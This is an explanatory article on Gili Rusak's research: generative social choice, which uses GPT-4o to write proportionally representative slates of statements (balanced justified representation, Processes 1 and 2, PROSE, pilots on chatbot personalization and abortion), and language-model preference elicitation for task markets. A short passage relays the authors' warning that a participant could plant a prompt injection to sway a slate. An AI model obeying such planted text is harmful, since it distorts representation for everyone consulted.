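# Gili Rusak on generative social choice and markets of AI agents

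## Who is Gili Rusak, and what does generative social choice guarantee?

Gili Rusak is a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard University. She works on economics and computation, which applies computer science to voting rules, auctions and markets. She and six co-authors developed generative social choice, a way of condensing what many people write about a question into a few statements that represent their views in proportion to how many people hold them. It relies on language models, AI systems trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language. Her later joint work applies such models to markets.

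In high school, Rusak worked with two collaborators at Siena College to build Codester, an Android app that teaches young children to program with arrows and symbols, as Siena College reported in *Computer Science Faculty Assist Student in Creating Award Winning App*. She then earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, where she joined a project on ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) fooled all seven visual detectors they tried by altering images too slightly for a person to notice. In *Unique Exams*, Rusak and Yan (2020) described how they generated individual exams for a probability course when the pandemic moved teaching online.

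Rusak turned to economics at Harvard. Sources differ on her advisers. Her personal page lists David Parkes and John Horton, while the page of Harvard's EconCS Group, apparently an older list, names Parkes and Ariel Procaccia. The most recent source, Parkes's resume of September 2026, lists Rusak as a current fifth-year student with Horton, of MIT, as her primary adviser.

### Why a ballot cannot choose a text

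Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Its theorems usually start from a short list of options fixed in advance. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which Rusak co-wrote with partial support from an OpenAI grant, identifies two obstacles to using the theory to choose a text.

One obstacle is that the best option may not be on the ballot. Voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could only choose to remain in the European Union or leave it. Intermediate arrangements might have had far more support, but no way of counting the votes could have selected them. The other is that nobody has rated a text that does not exist yet, and nobody could rate every possible three-sentence statement on abortion or climate policy. Citizens' assemblies write open-ended recommendations, but they do not scale to a whole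 population, and no theorem constrains what they recommend.

On online platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software picks out a representative subset. Theorists had already treated this as a committee election in which only submitted statements were candidates. Fish and colleagues make every well-formed, on-topic statement a candidate, whether or not anyone has written it. They also seek several statements, which may contradict each other, whereas earlier language-model systems aimed at a single consensus text for the whole group.

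A language model makes this feasible because it can write new statements and guess, from what a participant has written, how that person would rate them. But nobody can prove much about what a language model will output, so the framework has two parts. In the theoretical part, the researchers assume that the model answers certain requests perfectly, and prove what a procedure built on those answers guarantees. In the empirical part, they measure how close a real model comes to answering perfectly. One advantage of this division is that the theorems still hold as models improve, and better models come closer to meeting the assumption.

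However, the theorems below all assume perfect answers. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) write in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* that the guarantee no longer holds when the answers are imperfect. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) finds that models are weak at predicting opinions on contested topics, where the method would be most useful.

### What the model has to answer

Suppose n participants are to share a slate of k statements. Each participant has a utility for every possible statement, which is a number measuring how accurately and completely the statement captures their view. The procedure starts with only k and a list of the participants. It must obtain the statements and utilities through two kinds of request.

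A discriminative query takes one participant and one statement, and returns that participant's utility for the statement. A generative query takes a group of participants and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest utility in the group is as large as possible.

The number r sets how broad the statement's appeal must be. If r equals the size of the group, the goal is to find the statement whose lowest rating from any member is as high as possible. If r is 1, the statement will suit one person perfectly and may appeal to no one else. If r is 20 in a group of 100, the model must find a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, whatever the other 80 think. The query doesn't specify which 20, so the model has to identify a like-minded group as well as write the statement.

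### What counts as representation

If 100 people share a slate of five statements, any 20 who agree on something can reasonably ask for one of the statements, because they make up a fifth of the population. In general, with n people and k statements, a group needs n/k members to ask for one.

Justified representation, an older condition from the theory of committee elections, meets this claim only minimally. It applies where participants simply approve or disapprove of statements, and it requires that at least one person in every such group approve of something on the slate. A slate can meet this condition and still greatly distort the balance of opinion. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side, equally long, would give each person a statement they like, but a reader would think opinion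 was evenly split.

Fish and colleagues therefore introduced balanced justified representation (BJR), under which every statement has to stand for the same number of people. A slate satisfies BJR if there is some way to match each participant to one statement on it, with n/k participants per statement (rounded up or down where the division is not exact), so that no group can make the following complaint:

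- the group has at least n/k members;
- there is a statement, and a threshold θ, such that every member has a utility of at least θ for that statement;
- every member has a utility below θ for their own matched statement.

So the slate may not leave out a group that is large enough to deserve a statement and agrees on one. This guarantee is fairly weak, because it is met if even one member of the group reaches θ. In a group of exactly 20, the other 19 may still have a poor match.

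Fish and colleagues show that it is sometimes impossible to meet a stronger requirement than BJR, under which no group of n/k people would all be better off with some other statement. Suppose there are three participants and three statements. The first participant rates α at 2, γ at 1 and β at 0. The second rates β at 2, α at 1 and γ at 0, and the third rates γ at 2, β at 1 and α at 0. Three more people have the same circular tastes over three statements of their own, and no interest in the first three. The six must share a slate of three, so one of the trios gets at most one statement that it cares about. If that statement is α, the second and third participants would both prefer β, and two people are exactly n/k. If it is β or γ, a different pair objects. BJR avoids this problem because it counts an objection only when the other statement would lift everyone in the group above the same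 threshold.

BJR also reflects a view of what representation is. Suppose two participants are to be represented by a slate of two statements. Each has a statement that they rate at 3 and the other rates at 0, and both rate two blander statements at 2. Several older conditions add up each person's utilities over the whole slate, which favors the bland pair, worth 4 to each participant, over the specific pair, worth 3. Only the specific pair satisfies BJR. That seems right for a summary of public opinion, since two vague statements acceptable to everyone reveal little about who thinks what. The older conditions may be better for a committee that will go on to make many decisions. Fish and colleagues prove that each kind of condition permits slates that the other forbids.

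A proportional slate can also contain redundant statements. If 60 people in 100 think alike, they are entitled to three statements out of five, and BJR allows all three to make the same point. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, independently applied BJR to choosing among opinions that people had already written, and added a condition that discourages near-duplicates. On data from Remesh, no selection method was best on every democratic criterion, but theirs best balanced proportionality and diversity. They also note that checking BJR exactly is impractical for consultations with tens of thousands of votes.

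### Process 1, step by step

The procedure that achieves BJR is short. Fish and colleagues call it Process 1.

1. Put all n participants in a pool.
2. Use a generative query to find the statement that n/k people in the pool would rate highest, meaning the one whose (n/k)-th highest rating is as large as possible. Add it to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to predict how everyone in the pool would rate that statement. Remove the n/k people with the highest ratings, who now have their representative.
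4. Repeat with the people who remain, until the slate has k statements.

A small example shows how this differs from adding up scores. Six participants rate three statements from 0 to 6. Only two of the statements can go on the slate, so each of those two must represent three participants.

| Statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Third-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
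| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 3 |

Statement C has the highest total, so a rule based on totals would add it to the slate first. Process 1 instead ranks statements by their third-highest rating, which is 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so it picks A and removes participants 1, 2 and 3. Among the three who remain, the lowest rating is 0 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the process picks B. Every participant then has a statement they rate 4 or higher.

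The slate of A and C, by contrast, fails BJR. Participants 4, 5 and 6 make up half of the population and all rate B at 4 or higher, but no way of matching people to A and C gives any of these three more than a 3. With θ at 4, they have a valid complaint. The slate of B and C fails in the same way, because participants 1, 2 and 3 all rate A at 5 or more and would get at most 3.

The proof that Process 1 always works (Theorem 2 in the paper) is short. Suppose that a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement at θ or higher. Consider the first round in which the process removes any of them. The whole group is still in the pool when that round starts, so the generative query could return their statement, which at least n/k people in the pool rate at θ or higher. The query returns the statement with the best (n/k)-th highest rating, so that rating must be at least θ for the winning statement.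 Everyone removed in that round therefore rates the winner at θ or higher, including at least one member of the group, so the guarantee holds for the group.

With 100 participants and five statements, the process needs only five generative queries and at most 300 discriminative ones (100 in the first round, then 80, 60, 40 and 20). It uses only the order of the ratings, so relabelling the points of the scale doesn't change the result. But a 5 from one person should mean roughly the same as a 5 from another. The threshold in BJR is the same for everybody, so people who grade harshly have a harder time forming a group with a complaint.

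### When a query cannot take in everyone

In its first round, Process 1 runs a generative query over the whole population. To answer it, a language model needs a prompt with enough text about each participant to reveal their preferences, easily hundreds of tokens (word fragments) per person. GPT-4o, the model that Fish and colleagues used, accepts at most 128,000 tokens, and models may use very long prompts poorly. So the authors asked what happens to the guarantee if each generative query can cover only some of the participants.

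The guarantee is lost if the groups are even slightly smaller than n/k. Proposition 3 sets the limit at (n/k)(1 − 1/k) participants per query, which is 16 for 100 participants and five statements. In one example, all 100 people approve of a popular statement, and every group of up to 16 people also has a narrow statement that only its members approve of. Every query may return a narrow statement, which is a correct answer because everyone in the group likes it as much as the popular one. Five narrow statements cover at most 80 people, so at least 20 people, which is n/k, approve of nothing on the slate although they all approve of the popular statement. No number of additional generative or discriminative queries helps, because the popular statement never comes up.

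The guarantee holds again when queries can cover groups of n/k people, but it requires an impractical number of queries. Running a separate query for each possible group of that size and comparing the answers imitates a query over everybody (Proposition 4). For groups of 20 among 100 people, that means about 5 × 10²⁰ queries.

Theorem 5 shows that even with queries that cover an eighth of the population, any procedure that guarantees BJR needs at least (2/k)·e^(n/12k) queries in the worst case. The proof splits the population at random into k/2 camps and gives each camp one statement that all its members approve of. It again adds many narrow statements, each of which n/2k people approve of. A query returns a camp's statement only if the group contains about twice as many of that camp's members as expected by chance, which happens with a probability of at most e^(−n/12k). A procedure with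 too few queries will therefore probably never find a camp's statement. It then returns k narrow statements, which together cover at most half the population. At least one camp has n/k members in the uncovered half, which violates BJR.

How much this matters depends on the number of participants. For a slate of four, the formula gives a minimum of roughly four queries with about a hundred participants, which is no obstacle, but more than 10⁹⁰ with 10,000.

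### Why sampling can rescue the guarantee

Fish and colleagues call these cases contrived, and they seem so, because they need a population in which any random handful of people shares some opinion that everybody else rejects. In real populations, people who agree about one thing tend to agree about related things. If so, a random sample should be enough, as it is in an ordinary poll.

The sample has to be representative for every possible statement at once, whereas a poll's sample only has to be representative for one question. Among endless statements, there may be one that happens to appeal to the people in the sample and to nobody outside it. The VC dimension, a measure of complexity from machine learning theory, describes how much the set of statements allows for such coincidences. It is the largest number d for which there are d possible participants such that, for every subset of them,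 some statement scores above some threshold with exactly that subset.

If all opinions lie on a line from left to right and people prefer statements close to their own position, d is 2. With three people on the line, no statement can please the two at the ends but not the one in the middle. Fish and colleagues give an example with three dimensions, where people differ on social issues, fiscal issues and religiosity, and d is 4. Even without such geometry, d is finite as long as statements have a maximum length. Fish and colleagues roughly estimate that d is at most about 20 times the maximum number of words, or about 1,000 for statements of up to 50 words.

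Process 2 adapts Process 1 to samples. In each round it draws a random sample from the whole population, sets aside those who already have a representative, and runs the generative query on the rest. It leaves slack for sampling error. For a slate of five, it looks for the statement that 19 per cent of the sample would rate highest, where exact proportionality would call for 20, and then removes only 18 per cent of the population. After five rounds a tenth of the people remain. They are too few to form a group of 20 per cent, so any group large enough to have a claim has had a member removed in some round, and the argument for Process 1 still applies. The remaining tenth is then divided among the statements so that each represents 20 per cent of the population.

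Theorem 6 states that if the VC dimension is d, Process 2 satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ, using samples whose size is proportional to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)). This size does not depend on the population n, so it would be the same for a city or a country. On this basis, the authors write that the method can scale to a national audience even when the model can read only a limited amount of text.

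That is correct as a statement about growth, but the required samples are enormous. In the full version of the procedure, the sample size is 16·C·k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where C is a constant that the proof does not specify. Even if C were only 1, a slate of five statements in the three-dimensional example, with a 1 per cent chance of failure, would need a sample of about 100,000 people. At a few hundred tokens each, their opinions would total tens of millions of tokens, far beyond GPT-4o's limit. Because of the factor k⁴, doubling the number of statements multiplies the sample by at least 16. Bounds like this cover the worst case, and much smaller samples may well be enough in practice, though the theorem does not show that they are.

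Sampling shortens the prompts, but Process 2 still runs a discriminative query for each person in the pool in every round, so the number of calls to the model grows with the population. That may be practical for a one-off consultation. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) considers a more demanding use, in which a system selects a few representatives from many simulated individuals each time it answers a prompt. It credits the approach of Fish and colleagues with producing representative slates in that setting, but not with scaling to that many answers.

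## How well did the process represent people in its pilots?

Fish and colleagues first tried Process 1 on real opinions with a grant from OpenAI. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* offered ten grants of $100,000 for prototypes of a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. OpenAI expected each team to involve at least 500 people and to publish its findings and code. It did not intend the results to be binding, at least at first, and wrote that better methods mattered more than the specific answers. Applicants could choose from a list of questions, such as when AI assistants should give medical advice. Fish and colleagues chose to ask how far assistants like ChatGPT should adapt to each user's tastes.

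In January 2024, Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee reported in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) that nearly 1,000 applicants had competed for the ten grants. They credited the generative social choice team with a method that shows the range of opinions while finding some common ground. OpenAI also lists Rusak among the speakers at a demonstration day for the teams. Eloundou and Lee wrote that a new "Collective Alignment" team would build a system to collect public input and use it to shape OpenAI's models, and would run further pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. Lee had joined the new team by the time of an April talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). Eloundou and Lee did not report that any grant team's results had changed a model.

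### The 2023 pilot on chatbot personalization

In the early version of their paper, Fish and colleagues describe collecting free-text opinions from 100 US residents and using GPT-4 to turn them into a slate of five statements. The statements covered three main concerns: privacy and data security, user control, and truthfulness. Another 100 US residents then judged the slate, and 93 of them said that a statement on it captured their opinion "perfectly" (75) or "mostly" (18).

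Each statement was matched to 20 of these participants, and every group clearly preferred its own statement to the other four. Seven people felt less well represented, some for more than one reason. Four did not trust chatbot companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, while three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks. At least three doubted that chatbots could identify the truth. Even if all seven had agreed, they would have been too few to claim a statement under BJR.

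The figure of 93 is hard to interpret on its own, because few people object to privacy or truthfulness and a much simpler method might have done as well. The March 2025 revision of the paper reports a new pilot on abortion policy, where opinions conflict more sharply, and compares the slate with one from a simpler method.

### How GPT-4o answered the queries

The theorems assume perfect answers to queries, but the abortion pilot relied on GPT-4o's answers. The discriminative query was a single prompt that presented the task as helping someone fill in a survey. It contained the participant's written answers, their ratings of some example statements with their reasons, and a new statement, whose rating GPT-4o had to predict on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The predicted rating was the average of all seven numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each, rather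 than the most likely number. This produces fewer ties when Process 1 decides whom to remove.

Each of 100 participants had rated five example statements. To test the predictions, Fish and colleagues hid one rating at a time and asked GPT-4o to predict it from the rest. The mean error over 500 predictions was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Process 1 uses only the order of the ratings, so Fish and colleagues also compared pairs of predictions. When the true ratings differed, GPT-4o put 86.7 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most mistakes involved ratings only one point apart.

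For pairs about the same statement, the figure was 83.3 per cent. This figure is the most relevant to removing people from the pool, because at that step Process 1 has to rank participants by how much they like one statement. The test may still be easier than the real task, because the five example statements took distinct positions, whereas the process must often choose between candidate statements with almost the same meaning.

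The generative query was harder to implement. In the first pilot, the answers of a single prompt depended on its wording and on the order in which it described the participants. Statements for large groups also tended to be bland. With GPT-4o, a single prompt still paid too little attention to the number r, which sets how many people the statement should please. The authors found that the model wrote good statements for a given group, but was poor at finding people who could agree. They therefore separated the two tasks:

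1. GPT-4o summarizes each participant's answers as a list of short points.
2. The procedure picks 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rates how well each one fits each participant. Every participant thus has a profile of 50 numbers.
3. Standard clustering methods use the profiles to find groups of like-minded people.
4. GPT-4o writes a statement for each group, with the instruction to satisfy the least satisfied member as much as possible.
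5. Discriminative queries predict how everyone in the pool would rate each candidate, and the procedure keeps the one with the best r-th highest rating.

One test of the writing step took 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared statements that GPT-4o wrote for each group with the four its members had written. Each statement's score was the lowest rating that any of the four members was predicted to give it. A single generated statement scored higher than all four human ones in 61.1 per cent of cases, and the best of four generated statements did so in 79.0 per cent. If generated statements were no better than human ones, a single one would score highest 20 per cent of the time.

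Another test imitated the second round of Process 1, with 80 people in the pool and a statement needed for 20 of them. When a statement was written for one cluster of ten people, its 20th-highest rating was nearly as high as possible in about half of the trials, but it sometimes did badly. Choosing the best statement from four clusters almost always worked.

However, all the scores in these two tests are predicted ratings, because the participants never saw the generated statements. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the statements, so the tests would not reveal whether it overrates its own style. Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted rating also favors statements that the model overrated by chance. The tests therefore show that the process can find statements with high predicted ratings, but people would have to rate those statements to show whether they are good.

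Blair and Larson (2026) build fairness into the writing itself in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They treat writing a statement as a series of choices, one token at a time, and search for a text that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Their search improved on earlier methods by that measure, but it produces a single consensus statement, not a slate.

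### The abortion study

Fish and colleagues ran the new pilot on August 8 and 9, 2024. They recruited 100 US residents aged 22 or over through Prolific, an online survey platform. The sample matched the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote but was somewhat younger. Participants answered four open questions about abortion, summarized their position in three sentences, and rated the five example statements.

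Three of the five statements that Process 1 chose are clearly pro-choice. One would make abortion illegal in most cases. The last opposes abortion as birth control, but would allow it after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger. It also calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

This split fits the participants' own ratings. Of the 100 people, about 60 liked one of the two pro-choice example statements best, which entitles them to three statements. Another 17 preferred restricting abortion to certain circumstances, 15 wanted it to be illegal, and the remaining eight or so favored a limit after the first trimester. No statement on the slate clearly represents this last group, but it is too small to be entitled to one under BJR. The three pro-choice statements are nearly interchangeable, and each group in the later survey gave them similar ratings. The slate therefore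 shows how common the pro-choice view is, but little about how the people who hold it differ.

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o all 100 participants' answers in one prompt and asked it directly for five statements. A new sample of 100 people then rated all ten statements in random order, without knowing which slate each came from. Within each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible.

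| Result among 100 new participants | Process 1 | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of own matched statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Felt "exceptionally" represented (6) | 54 | 50 |
| Felt "excellently" represented (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Felt less than "well" represented (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint | 5 | 9 |

84 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the slate from Process 1, and 78 by the other slate. The mean rating over all ten statements was only 2.74, so participants did not give high marks to everything.

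The last row of the table comes from a partial test of BJR. For each slate, the test measured the largest group that could make a BJR complaint in favor of a statement on the other slate, ignoring the minimum size of 20. For the slate from Process 1, the largest group had five people, who preferred a statement in favor of banning abortion in all cases. For the slate from the direct prompt, it had nine, who preferred a pro-choice statement. BJR covers every possible statement, but this test tried only five against each slate, so another statement might attract a larger group.

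### What the matching and the comparison show

People were matched to statements after they had rated them, which raises the figures for both slates. Suppose someone rates the three pro-choice statements at 6, 5 and 4. The matching gives this person the statement they rated 6 unless the limit of 20 people per statement prevents it. A process that had to assign people before seeing their ratings might have given them the one they rated 4. The figure of 84 therefore comes from the most favorable way to divide these people among the statements. This is consistent with BJR, which requires only that a suitable matching exist. But nobody tested the matching that Process 1 itself makes, because the original participants never rated the statements it assigned to them.

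A later experiment by Boehmer and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. They scored a related system using its own matching, and found that a new matching based on the final scores would typically have raised the average by about 15 per cent. Their data and scale differed, so this percentage cannot simply be subtracted from the results on abortion.

Both slates benefited from late matching, so it does not obviously make the comparison between them unfair. It may still have helped the slate from Process 1 slightly more, because people's ratings of similar statements vary a little by chance, and that slate's three near-duplicates gave the matching more chances to pick a high rating.

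The slates also differ by only 0.16 points in the mean and six people out of 100. If two equally good slates went to separate samples of 100 people, a difference of six or more would arise by chance roughly three times in ten. Here the same people rated both slates, which probably makes the comparison more precise, and the slate from Process 1 did at least as well at every level of the scale. But each method produced only one slate, on one topic, and another run of either could change the result by as much as the current gap.

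The direct prompt was not a strong competitor either. It was a request for GPT-4o to write five different beliefs, each of which as many people as possible would agree with, with no instruction to make the slate reflect how many people held each view. So it is not surprising that only two of its statements were plainly pro-choice, or that the people with a complaint wanted another pro-choice one. The study is good evidence that five statements can represent most people well on a divisive issue, but weak evidence that Process 1 is needed to find them.

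### Manipulation, bias and a final vote

The pilots relied on participants answering in good faith. Fish and colleagues warn that a malicious participant could write a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction rather than an opinion. One answer could then sway a statement meant to represent many people. They also worry that language models' known biases against some groups and viewpoints could affect both the statements the model writes and its predictions of who would like them.

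Some participants had also let a language model write for them. After checking submissions by hand, the researchers excluded four of 110 from the first abortion survey and five of 110 from the second for this reason. One submission included a notice that the user had reached the limit of the free plan for GPT-4o, and a more careful user would have been harder to detect.

For high-stakes uses, the paper proposes to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the finished slate alongside statements written by other participants. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a BJR violation. Otherwise they could run the process again, or choose a slate that satisfies BJR among the statements people had voted on. The paper argues that this would do no worse than a conventional process, even if someone had completely corrupted the model's answers.

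This argument holds for BJR, but BJR is a limited safeguard. The vote would expose a slate that left out a large group if some participant had written a statement the group liked better. It might not expose a slight slant in wording that people find tolerable. If 100 people each wrote a statement, having everyone rate all of them and the five on the slate would also take 10,500 ratings, and that total grows with the square of the number of participants. A larger consultation would have to rely on a sample of the votes.

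A final vote may also help the public trust a process that uses AI. Eloundou and Lee reported in OpenAI's update that some participants in the grant projects felt nervous about the use of AI in writing policy. One team found that the public still saw a process as trustworthy and legitimate when it combined AI with non-AI steps, such as a final vote.

### Guarantees when the answers are imperfect

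The pilots measured the errors in GPT-4o's answers, but the theorems behind Process 1 assume there are none. Boehmer and colleagues, who include two of Rusak's co-authors but not Rusak, designed a process whose guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. They aim to give x per cent of the people control over about x per cent of the words. With 100 people and 100 words, for example, a 30-word statement needs 30 supporters.

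The new process starts at the highest level of the rating scale. It looks for the statement that the largest number of remaining people would rate at that level, first under a very short length limit and then under longer ones. If a statement has as many predicted supporters as its length requires, the process adds it to the slate and removes that number of its supporters. If no statement at any length has enough support, the process moves down one level and repeats the search.

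Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β. A statement from the generative query may have only a fraction γ of the support of the best one, and its supporters may like it less by up to δ. The model may search only among statements shorter than the limit by a factor μ, because GPT-4o often wrote less than allowed. By Theorem 3.2, no group can have a complaint despite these errors if a complaint requires the group to be larger than usual by a factor of 1/(γμ) and its members to fall short of the threshold θ by more than 2β + δ. The error β counts twice because it can hide support for a good statement and also make people seem happier with their own statement than they are.

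Moderate errors weaken the guarantee considerably. If β and δ are both 1 and γ and μ are both 0.85, a group has to be about 38 per cent larger than usual for the guarantee to apply, which means 28 people instead of 20. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 6, every member must also rate the same alternative statement at least four levels above their own. The theorem would therefore allow a slate in which every member of a large group rated their statement 3, even if they would all have rated another statement 6.

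No procedure can guarantee a loss in ratings smaller than 2β + δ (Theorem 3.3). The paper also proves that the increase in group size is close to the smallest possible for slates with many statements. In simulations with 60 artificial participants, the process did much better than this worst case. It still violated the exact form of the guarantee in 45 of 100 runs with the moderate errors above, and in none with perfect answers.

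It is not clear which values apply to GPT-4o. The theorem requires a limit on the error of every prediction, but the 0.93 that Fish and colleagues measured is an average, so some of their predictions must have been further off.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their process, PROSE, on four sets of existing texts. Three sets each had 80 patient reviews of either a birth control drug or an obesity drug. The fourth had suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, for improving their city. The limit was about 160 words. Since the writers were not available to rate the results, the researchers used a separate, more elaborate GPT-4o prompt to estimate how each writer would rate their matched statement from 1 to 6.

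| Mean estimated rating | Birth control, even spread of ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One statement per cluster of similar texts | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Direct prompt with the texts | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
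| Direct prompt without the texts | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE had the highest mean in every column, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Both exceptions were in the obesity data, where a prompt that contained none of the reviews came close to PROSE. The direct prompts included a request for proportional representation, and their slates had the advantage of late matching, while PROSE's did not. In both respects, this was a fairer test of a careful process against a simple prompt than the abortion study.

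It is weaker in another respect, because no human rated any of the statements. The researchers used a different prompt for scoring to keep the evaluation separate from PROSE, and found that the scores correlated only weakly with PROSE's predictions. That makes the scoring more independent, but two weakly correlated estimates of the same preferences cannot both be accurate.

PROSE also did not achieve exact proportionality. The authors checked whether each of 100 statements that PROSE had generated along the way gave some group a valid complaint against the final slate. Between 5 and 19 did, depending on the dataset, compared with 13 to 68 for the other methods. The process also required a lot of computation for such small groups, using 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens and taking 31 to 65 minutes per dataset. The authors found that the quality of the generative query started to decline when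 it had to cover too many people with diverse opinions.

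## Can a language model report a person's preferences well enough to run a market?

A model that can predict how someone would rate a statement may also be able to predict how they would rate a job, a course or a school. That would be useful because many good rules for allocating such things are hardly used. They require detailed preferences, which take people a lot of effort to give. Ranking 50 options takes many comparisons, and some rules also depend on how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Economists call gathering this information preference elicitation. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested whether a language model could do most of this work from a taste description, a short free-text account of what a person likes and dislikes.

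A description of someone's tastes can cover options they have never seen. If a person writes that they love crisp, tart fruit but avoid pits, that tells us something about their preferences for every fruit, including ones the shop doesn't stock yet. The open questions were whether people can describe their tastes in a paragraph, and whether a model can interpret that paragraph accurately enough to improve what they get. Upwork, a freelancing platform, helped fund the study, and Horton and Manning have financial interests in a company that uses generative AI for research.

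### How people rank 50 tasks

The participants were 781 workers on Prolific, the survey platform that Fish and colleagues also used. Each first wrote advice to a friend who would pick Prolific tasks on their behalf. They then ranked 50 realistic tasks, shown in random order, that differed in length (5 to 45 minutes), pay ($10 to $20 an hour) and type of work. Participants could earn a bonus for advice that matched their later ranking.

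Most people moved their favorites to the top and left much of the list roughly as they had found it. The researchers measured this by counting the fewest single-task moves that would turn each person's starting list into their final one. The average was about 19, compared with about 39 for lists in random order. None of 1,000 simulated random lists needed fewer than 34 moves, but about 90 per cent of the participants' lists did, so most lists were partly unsorted. MBA students who ranked 31 companies for a semester-long project did the same to a lesser degree, even though they had days to think and the result would affect them.

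The descriptions included details that a ranking would not easily reveal. One worker ruled out any task that needed a microphone or webcam. Another avoided anything about animals after seeing upsetting material in a study that gave no warning.

### From a paragraph to a utility

The researchers turned each description into utilities between 0 and 1. They gave 1 to the task at the top of the person's own list. The model picked the task that fit the description worst, and that task got 0. For each remaining task, the model estimated how the person would compare it with a lottery between the favorite and the worst. A task is worth 0.7 if the person would be indifferent between it and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the favorite and a 30 percent chance of the worst. This resembles the discriminative query in generative social choice, except that each person's scale runs from their own worst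 task to their own favorite.

The researchers checked the utilities by comparing the implied order of tasks with each person's own list, leaving out the favorite. The two orders disagreed on clearly fewer pairs of tasks than random lists would. They also disagreed less for people who had moved more tasks (the correlation between moves and disagreement was −0.38). The researchers infer that the model is probably more accurate than the comparison suggests, because half-sorted lists are a poor standard. That is plausible, but people who rank carefully may also write better descriptions, in which case the model's utilities could still be inaccurate for everyone else.

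### Three ways to allocate the tasks

The experiment compared three rules, each of which gives a person at most one task:

- **Random serial dictatorship** puts people in a random order, and each in turn takes the highest task on their list that is still free. It needs only rankings.
- **The Hylland-Zeckhauser market** gives everyone the same budget of artificial money to buy chances of getting tasks. Prices are set so that demand for each task matches supply, and a lottery then turns the chances into an assignment. It needs utilities.
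- **The single job application** lets each person apply for one task. If several people choose the same one, a random applicant gets it and the others get nothing.

Utilities can help because people with the same ranking can differ in how much they like each task. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat all rank task X over Y over Z, but Ann likes Y almost as much as X, while Bob and Cat barely care for Y.

| | Ann | Bob | Cat |
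|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Utility of Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average result, random serial dictatorship | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average result, Hylland-Zeckhauser market | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under random serial dictatorship, each person has a one-third chance of each task. In the market, suppose everyone has a budget of 1 and the prices of X, Y and Z are 2, 1 and 0. Ann can afford either Y for certain, worth 0.9 to her, or an even chance of X or Z, worth 0.5, so she buys Y. Bob and Cat would get only 0.1 from Y, so each takes the even chance of X or Z. Demand adds up to exactly one of each task, and all three do better than under random serial dictatorship. A rule that used only the rankings could not find this trade, because all three people rank the tasks the same way.

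The researchers built two artificial markets of 50 people around each participant. The congested market contained the 49 people whose rankings were most similar to the participant's, and the uncongested market contained the 49 whose rankings were least similar. Similarity depended mostly on the top of the rankings. Random serial dictatorship used people's own rankings, and the single application used a choice they had made at the end of the first session. Only the Hylland-Zeckhauser market used the model's utilities.

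The experiment therefore changes both the allocation rule and the source of the preferences, so either could explain how well the Hylland-Zeckhauser market does. Running random serial dictatorship on the model's rankings as well would have helped to separate the two.

### What people chose

Two days later, 704 of the participants returned. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to either their congested or their uncongested market and showed them the tasks that the three rules had given them in that market. The tasks appeared in random order, without labels showing which rule had produced each one, and each person picked the task they liked best.

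| | Uncongested | Congested |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the task from the single application | about 45% | about 30% |
| Chose the task from random serial dictatorship | about 35% | the largest share |
| Chose the task from the Hylland-Zeckhauser market | about 20% | less than 35% |
| At least one rule gave them their first choice | 63% | 26% |
| At least one rule gave them a top-ten choice | 83% | 67% |

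The two Hylland-Zeckhauser figures are inferred from the other shares because the paper describes the Hylland-Zeckhauser share only in words. All the shares are approximate. If half of the 704 people were in each condition, the uncongested shares would give a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far choices depart from an even split) of about 33. The paper reports 15.2, so the true shares may have been more even. For the congested condition, the paper prints the p-value, 0.017, where the statistic should be.

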